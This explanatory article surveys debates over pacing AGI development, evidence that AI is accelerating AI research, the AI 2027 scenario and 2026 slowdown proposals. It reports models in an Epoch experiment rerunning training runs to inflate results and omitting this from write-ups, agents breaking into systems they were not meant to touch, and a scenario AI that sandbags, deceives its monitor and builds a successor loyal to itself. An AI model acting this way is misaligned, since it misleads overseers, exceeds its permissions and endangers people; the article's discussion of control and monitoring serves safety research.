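# Constrained and unconstrained AGI development, and whether greater intelligence makes AI safer

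## What are constrained and unconstrained AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. In constrained development, companies or governments set safety limits on how fast AI advances, how capable it becomes, what kinds of systems people build or how people use them. In unconstrained development, competition and what is technically possible determine the pace and direction, and only ordinary law applies. The choice between them depends largely on how intelligence relates to safety. Someone who expects danger to grow with capability has a much stronger reason to want limits than someone who expects smarter systems to be safer.

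### AGI, alignment and safety

Researchers set different thresholds for AGI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set it at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models' abilities are so uneven across tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), another Google DeepMind team, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

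Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, usually defined as AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition: AI that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A ban on superintelligence using their definition would permit systems that the usual definition rules out.

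Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its aims. Genewein and colleagues take as their guide a similar measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether a task is worth doing, so excelling at a harmful task raises it as much as excelling at an equally simple harmless one.

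Alignment is how well a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Safety is a low chance that the system causes serious harm, whether through its aims, its errors or its users. An aligned system can still do harm if it lacks information. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The line burns out, causing a power cut.

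A misaligned system can also do no harm. Suppose a coding model would plant a back door in its code whenever it had the chance. Its developer gives it no network access, has a second system check every line and throws away anything suspicious, and no back door gets through. This kind of safety lasts only as long as the safeguards work. Shah and colleagues plan a similar line of defence, in which the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider.

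Greater capability has opposite effects on safety in these two cases. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, and a more competent grid agent might well have known about the line. But they also expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so the developer would have more trouble supervising a more capable coding model.

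*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. On that usage, alignment rises with capability by definition. Newer models may therefore be better aligned in this sense, but that leaves open what a very capable system would do if it had aims its developers never intended.

### What a constraint can limit

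A limit on pace lengthens the time between one generation of systems and the next. The basic reason for such a limit, according to Carlsmith (2026) in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity. A single company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down and use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Proposals for whole industries range from pacing, which slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up, to a pause, which halts them for a time or until developers meet some condition.

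Under a limit on capability level, nobody builds AI above a certain level, such as superintelligence, however long they have had to prepare. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls it a "costly non-failure" if humanity keeps control of AI this way but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. The same essay mentions a limit on the kind of system, a global moratorium on autonomous general agents that would still allow more tool-like AI. Limits on use leave developers free to build what they like. Shah and colleagues suggest giving only vetted users access to models with dangerous capabilities, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes to guard against mistakes.

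A developer can adopt one of these limits without the others. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company released its model Claude Mythos Preview to only a small set of outside customers, while its own staff used the model heavily for coding and research. This restricted who could use the model but did not slow the company's research.

"Constrained" and "unconstrained" are the ends of a scale. At the constrained end, nearly all AI development would be shut down indefinitely. At the unconstrained end, developers would still have to obey the law and sell products that work. Regimes between the ends also differ in whether they provide a way for development to proceed. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once developers have shown it to be safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler to design,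 but Carlsmith objects that a regime that does nothing else can leave one of the trickiest problems unaddressed, which is how to continue the alignment research that the halt was supposed to allow time for.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that people who disagree about the dangers of AI differ rather little on present facts. They studied interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has hosted many prominent figures in AI. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They labelled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.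 This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and found no invented content.

The researchers catalogued 143 causal mechanisms from this material, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI leads to a good or bad result. Only 70 of them (38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic) concern existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Another 38 concern jobs, and 35 concern human relationships.

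Koçak and colleagues studied why people disagree about existential risk by pairing optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looking for conflicting premises. They then identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how much they talked about it, its share would be the same in both columns below.

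| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, illustrate the pattern. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Four of their other disagreements follow from the one about gradual progress. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists tend to see it as a process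 whose capabilities and failures exceed human foresight.

Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give on air may differ from the ones that persuaded them. The method may also miss clashes of value, since speakers often leave their values unstated. But in the debate about AI companions, values made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises. This is some evidence that the method can detect such clashes, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

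### Four assumed relations between intelligence and safety

The catalogue contains four beliefs about how intelligence affects safety. Four guests argued that safety rises with intelligence, because a system clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics, and would not pursue one narrow goal to the point of catastrophe. Three argued that danger grows with capability, because a more capable system does more damage when it fails.

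Three others held that intelligence and safety are independent. In their view, a highly intelligent system can still be controlled, so the outcome depends on whether people keep control. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, also separates the two, though its defenders usually draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

Nine guests thought the outcome depended on whether safety work was done in time. They feared that capabilities would advance faster than safeguards, so that very powerful systems would arrive before anyone was ready. Many people who don't want to halt AI hold a version of this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) was written for a meeting that aimed to encourage investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities.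 Its contributors include staff of the leading developers.

| Assumed relation | Trajectory it favours | Outcome claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and safety rise together | Unconstrained | Smarter systems behave better, and delay prolongs reliance on worse ones |
| Danger grows with capability | A ceiling on capability, or a halt | Catastrophe above some level, tolerable risk below it |
| The two are independent | Limits on kind or use, at any pace | Good or bad according to the aims and controls that people build in |
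| Safety depends on work done in time | A slower pace, or faster safety research | Safe if the work stays ahead, dangerous if it falls behind |

Some of these beliefs are compatible. A person can think that aims are independent of intelligence and conclude that danger grows with capability, because a more capable system with bad aims can do more damage. The beliefs also leave out the most common optimistic argument about existential risk, made by ten guests, that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. On that view, whether greater intelligence makes AI safer is hardly a question yet.

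People who share the fourth belief can still disagree about how a slower pace would help. If most of the risk comes with each advance to a stronger system (a step hazard), extra time to prepare helps. But if the risk builds up with every month that a dangerous system exists (a state hazard), waiting while one exists adds to it.

### What "safer" can mean

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and that each failure costs $10,000. Its successor misbehaves in only 1 task in 10,000, but people trust it with bigger jobs, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected harm per task is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost:

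- Older model: 1/1,000 × $10,000 = $10
- Successor: 1/10,000 × $1,000,000 = $100

In this invented example, the older model would be expected to fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks and cause $10 million in damage, while the successor would fail about 100 times and cause $100 million. To do no more harm per task than the older model, the successor would have to fail no more than once in 100,000 tasks. Two people could therefore disagree about which model is safer without either being mistaken, if one counts failures and the other adds up the damage.

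Whether to use the successor depends on more than expected harm. If it earned $1,000 more per task, many firms would accept the extra $90 in expected harm. That trade makes sense when someone can pay for the losses and recover from them, but much less so when a single failure could be irreversible, which is the case that worries most advocates of restraint.

Something like this has already happened. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, and rated the overall risk from it "very low, but higher than for previous models". It noted that the model was much more capable than its predecessors, that people used it with more autonomy, and that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss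 of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's analogy that a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice.

Anthropic's method splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful, which better alignment lowers, and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security, which greater skill can raise. The rating is a developer's judgement of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate, but it shows that a company can sincerely describe a model as both better aligned and riskier.

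### Carlsmith's capability frontier and safety range

Carlsmith's 2025 essay offers a simple model of what safe AI development requires. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The developer must keep its frontier within its safety range, and whether it does depends on three factors.

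- **Safety progress** extends the range. It includes better control over an AI's motivations, tighter limits on its options for going rogue, and defences in the wider world.
- **Risk evaluation** locates the frontier and the edge of the range, and forecasts where the next step would lead. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here.
- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. The means include one company's caution, agreements between rivals, and law.

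Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave containing slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a fairly weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until they have cleared the way (restraint). The lamp is of little use unless the explorers can see the slime, and seeing it does not help if they cannot stop walking.

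The model is deliberately crude, and Carlsmith lists much of what it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, so a system might be inside the range for chemistry but outside it for hacking. Safety is a matter of degree. Many developers each have their own frontier and range, so one company's caution does not protect anyone from a careless rival, and all of them are tempted to take bigger risks for fear of losing ground.

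Carlsmith argues from this picture that restraint matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they will also need time to do it. He assumes that losing control of AI is a realistic danger and explicitly sets aside objections from people who think it is not. In the same essay, he grants that restraint can backfire, for example by concentrating power or giving authoritarian states an advantage.

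The model doesn't specify where the safety range ends. Carlsmith allows that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might set no upper limit, which is roughly the view that intelligence and safety rise together. If danger grows with capability, the limit is fixed and frontier capabilities have to stay below it. If danger and capability are independent, the limit depends on the kind of system, and developers can infer little about safety from how capable a system is. If safety depends on research being done in time, the limit rises as fast as that research progresses, which may or may not be as fast as the frontier advances.

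## What is expected to happen if nothing holds development back?

The most dramatic forecasts of unconstrained development depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

### How the loop would work

The loop begins with competition, because a developer that is months ahead wins customers, investment and staff. Every developer therefore has a reason to use its best models to build the next one as soon as possible. At first the models write code and run experiments that human researchers have chosen. As they improve, they take over more of the work, including decisions about what to try. The next model then arrives sooner and is a better researcher than the last.

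Genewein and colleagues explain why this could go beyond exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. If AI progress raises the rate of AI progress, growth can become hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising and capability mathematically reaches infinity in finite time. No physical process does this, and they expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape at some point, but nobody knows where that point lies for AI research.

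Safety testing doesn't automatically speed up when research does. Suppose each generation of models takes 12 months to build and three months to test. If research doubles in speed, the next model takes six months to build, and testing fills half of that time instead of a quarter. If research quadruples in speed, the next model is ready just as testing of the previous one ends. AI can help with testing too, but people then have to decide how far to trust that AI.

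### Signs that the loop has begun

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

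The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but also that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

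Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. The public has a benchmark trend, whose size depends heavily on method, and the judgement of researchers who saw more and took no payment from the company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

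While METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the whole industry to slow its capability gains so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time, as one would expect if competition sets the pace.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the developer uses that power. Better research mainly improves efficiency, so efficiency has to rise well over twice as fast for capability to rise twice as fast.

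According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, over the past decade the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year and efficiency about 3-fold, or 12-fold together. Going twice as fast means squaring that, to 144-fold a year. If computing power still grows 4-fold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold. Since 36 is roughly 3 to the power of 3.3, efficiency would have to improve about 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

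Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula that gives the two equal weight:

research output ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power held fixed, doubling the output takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the speed-up that Anthropic's researchers now need at perhaps 10 times. Staff there informally report about 12. These estimates depend heavily on giving labour and computing power equal weight. If labour had a weight of two thirds, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to roughly 3 to 5. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but if the acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

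OpenAI's figures show a sharper acceleration. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

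A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The fast decline could therefore come from two years of human research and unused computing power taking effect at once. If so, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a self-improvement loop should keep it going. Another year of data would help to tell the two explanations apart.

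Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. He also writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain.

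METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures finished models by their 50% horizon. This is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

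The tasks behind the 27-hour horizon are mostly self-contained software problems with answers that a program can check, and the human experts started them without prior context, as a new hire would. The horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. The growth trend is more robust than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

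### What the models could not do

The strongest evidence on the other side is an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could carry out a piece of AI research from the first idea to the final result. They chose a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for the tested models to have seen it. Owen and Bye asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent something that beat a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

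Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its technique slowed training. Both models reran almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, still could not match the human method.

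METR found a similar limit in its own tests. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

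These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Epoch AI tested whether models can replace researchers, while METR estimated how much faster a laboratory moves when researchers use models. A laboratory could speed up a great deal while people still supply the ideas and catch the false results. But people would then limit how fast the loop could run, since a company can't hire or train people with good judgement ten times faster. It is unclear whether models will soon acquire that judgement. The evidence that they won't is thin, because it covers only one training method and a handful of models, and companies keep stronger models in-house. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models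 rule this out.

The inflated write-ups also matter for safety. If researchers have to check every result, they spend more of their time checking as the models produce more, and competition gives companies a reason to skip the checks.

### AI 2027

The most detailed account of how the loop could end in catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds models mainly to automate AI research. Early in 2027 China steals one of them, and after that every proposal to slow down seems to mean losing to China. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher whose many copies make about a year's algorithmic progress every week.

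Agent-4 does not have the aims that OpenBrain intended. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and it has learned to care about succeeding and to act honest. Its overseers can no longer follow its work, so they rely on an older and weaker model to watch it. That model collects worrying signs, such as Agent-4 doing better at alignment research when someone adds noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. An employee leaks the evidence, and in October a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

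In the "race" ending, the committee continues development because China is only months behind. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that the government gives it more and more responsibility. American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace that serves their own interests. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

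In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older model and trains new ones that must reason in readable English. The government pools other American companies' computing power under OpenBrain to protect the lead. OpenBrain builds an aligned superintelligence in 2028, and the United States reaches a deal with China. Most people become rich, but a small committee ends up with extraordinary power.

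Both endings assume that ordinary training gives a very capable system aims that nobody chose, and that its capability helps it hide them. The slowdown ending also assumes that a few months of work is enough to fix this if the system's reasoning is readable, that evidence of the problem arrives in time, and that OpenBrain's lead is long enough to allow the delay. If alignment takes ten years, the committee's caution only postpones the disaster. If current methods already work, the race might turn out well. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the most plausible outcome, and the slowdown ending as the likeliest way that humans could stay in control from the same decision. The race is therefore its forecast for unconstrained development, while the happier ending depends on a constraint that OpenBrain and the government adopt at the last moment.

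Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates closer again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's assessment that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

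Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict on the same scenario, finding that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. Both could be right, because Lifland and colleagues compared the speed of progress, while Naam compared what models can reliably finish. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people in the same organisation with the same data often disagree widely on timelines. An early date would be little evidence that Agent-4's hidden aims are realistic, and the catastrophe depends on those aims.

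### The case for acceleration

Accelerationists base their case on what intelligence has done for people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that human intelligence lies behind almost every improvement in health, wealth and knowledge, and that AI can now give everyone much more of it, including a patient tutor for every child. He expects the benefits to spread because sellers make the most money from the largest market. The cost estimates of Genewein and colleagues fit that expectation. If the computing cost of a given AI job falls to a quarter each year, a rate they consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

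Supporters of unconstrained development also see wide distribution as the answer to misuse and tyranny. Andreessen wants large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to build as fast as they can, without licences that would shield incumbents from competition. He wants governments to use AI to defend against criminals, who will also have it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found, warns against letting a few institutions control the strongest systems. On this view, if many people hold comparable AI, no one can force a mistake on everyone else.

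The remaining part of the argument is that developers learn most by releasing products to many people and fixing what breaks, because nobody can find all of a technology's faults in advance. If developers waited for proof of safety, they would miss the experience needed to produce it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle and blames it for holding back nuclear power.

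Andreessen denies that AI has aims of its own. He sees it as a machine that people own and control, and considers the fear that it will decide to kill anyone a category mistake. On this view, an AI's safety does not depend on its intelligence, and the danger comes from the people who use it. Correcting AI's problems through use also depends on failures staying visible and small enough to survive.

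During 2026, agents from several developers broke into outside systems that their makers had not meant them to touch. These break-ins are hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine without desires does only what its owner wants, because a system can pursue an assigned task by means that nobody chose. An accelerationist can fairly reply that the damage was mostly minor and that developers are now learning from it, as the theory predicts. But this kind of learning works if people understand one model's failures before they depend on the next, and the self-improvement loop would give them less time to do so.

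### AI as a normal technology

Other optimists doubt that there will be any sudden change to prepare for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Factories needed about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, and that caution is sometimes justified. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

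Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption already provides much of the protection that a special limit would. Businesses give a system more responsibility as it earns trust, so an AI could take over the world only if people first gave it great power without a record of reliability. The two also think much of safety lies outside the model, because engineers can restrict a system's access, monitor its actions and build in circuit breakers, whether or not its aims are right. They oppose confining AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks. Like Andreessen, they treat intelligence and safety as largely independent, but they expect that keeping AI under control will take work.

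Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average, and the researchers note that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

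The self-improvement loop, however, needs very few adopters. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new model, while the company that built it can use it for research the same day. METR found its acceleration inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even a highly capable model in a laboratory has to pass through slow human institutions before it changes much outside. That answer is good for jobs and for harm from products that people choose to use, but weaker for a system that breaks out of its restrictions, because slow adoption limits what people allow an AI to do, not what it does without permission. Safety would then depend on the access controls and circuit breakers holding against an increasingly capable system.

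### *From AGI to ASI*

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues mostly consider a world in which AI capability keeps rising, though they mention AI as a normal technology as another possible future. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger versions of current systems, new kinds of system, large collectives of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Several could happen at once. They also discuss what might slow each route, and treat the strength of these obstacles as an open research question.

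The forecast covers what is technically possible and, by assumption, leaves out safety as well as legal and regulatory constraints. This is a reasonable way to limit its scope, but it excludes some of the strongest constraints on the pace of development. A developer whose research models produce inflated results has to slow down and check them, and a serious accident could lead a government to stop development altogether.

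The routes would also pose different problems for safety. Developers could reuse many, though perhaps not all, of their present tests on larger versions of current systems. A new kind of system might make those tests useless. A collective could cause harm that no test of a single agent would reveal. In recursive improvement, a developer would use an AI it has only partly checked to build one it understands even less. Treating the projected growth as a forecast means assuming that each system along the way is safe enough to help build the next.

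## What limits on the pace of development are proposed?

Proposals to limit the pace of AI range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Supporters of the milder proposals usually call them pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast AI advances and adjusting the speed to what institutions can handle. Leicht considers a pause a mistake because development would later resume from a worse position. But Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

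The mildest proposal is to prepare ways to slow development without yet imposing any limits. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option of buying time because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. The statement doesn't specify when anyone should use that option.

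### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
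2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

When others proposed slowing AI in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei now believes that having an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

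Two developments convinced Amodei that the matter was urgent. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

This case for a slowdown assumes that safety depends on researchers doing the necessary work in time, and that they achieve more when they have capable models to study. But if stronger models were always better to study, there would always be a reason to wait for one more generation before slowing down. Amodei wants to slow down now because he thinks the dangerous generation is close.

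Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). In the same article, Altman said progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

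Some critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for pacing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Altman replied in effect that OpenAI could start on safety work without new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

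President Trump rejected the call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted the need for some regulation without giving specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

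The White House later moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. It issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and began working to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure slows development by itself, but better information could make a later slowdown easier to arrange.

Amodei's plan also has a time limit unless China joins it. He accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese companies, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

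### Waiting periods

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to go with the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

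The proposal's most direct limit on pace is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

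He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

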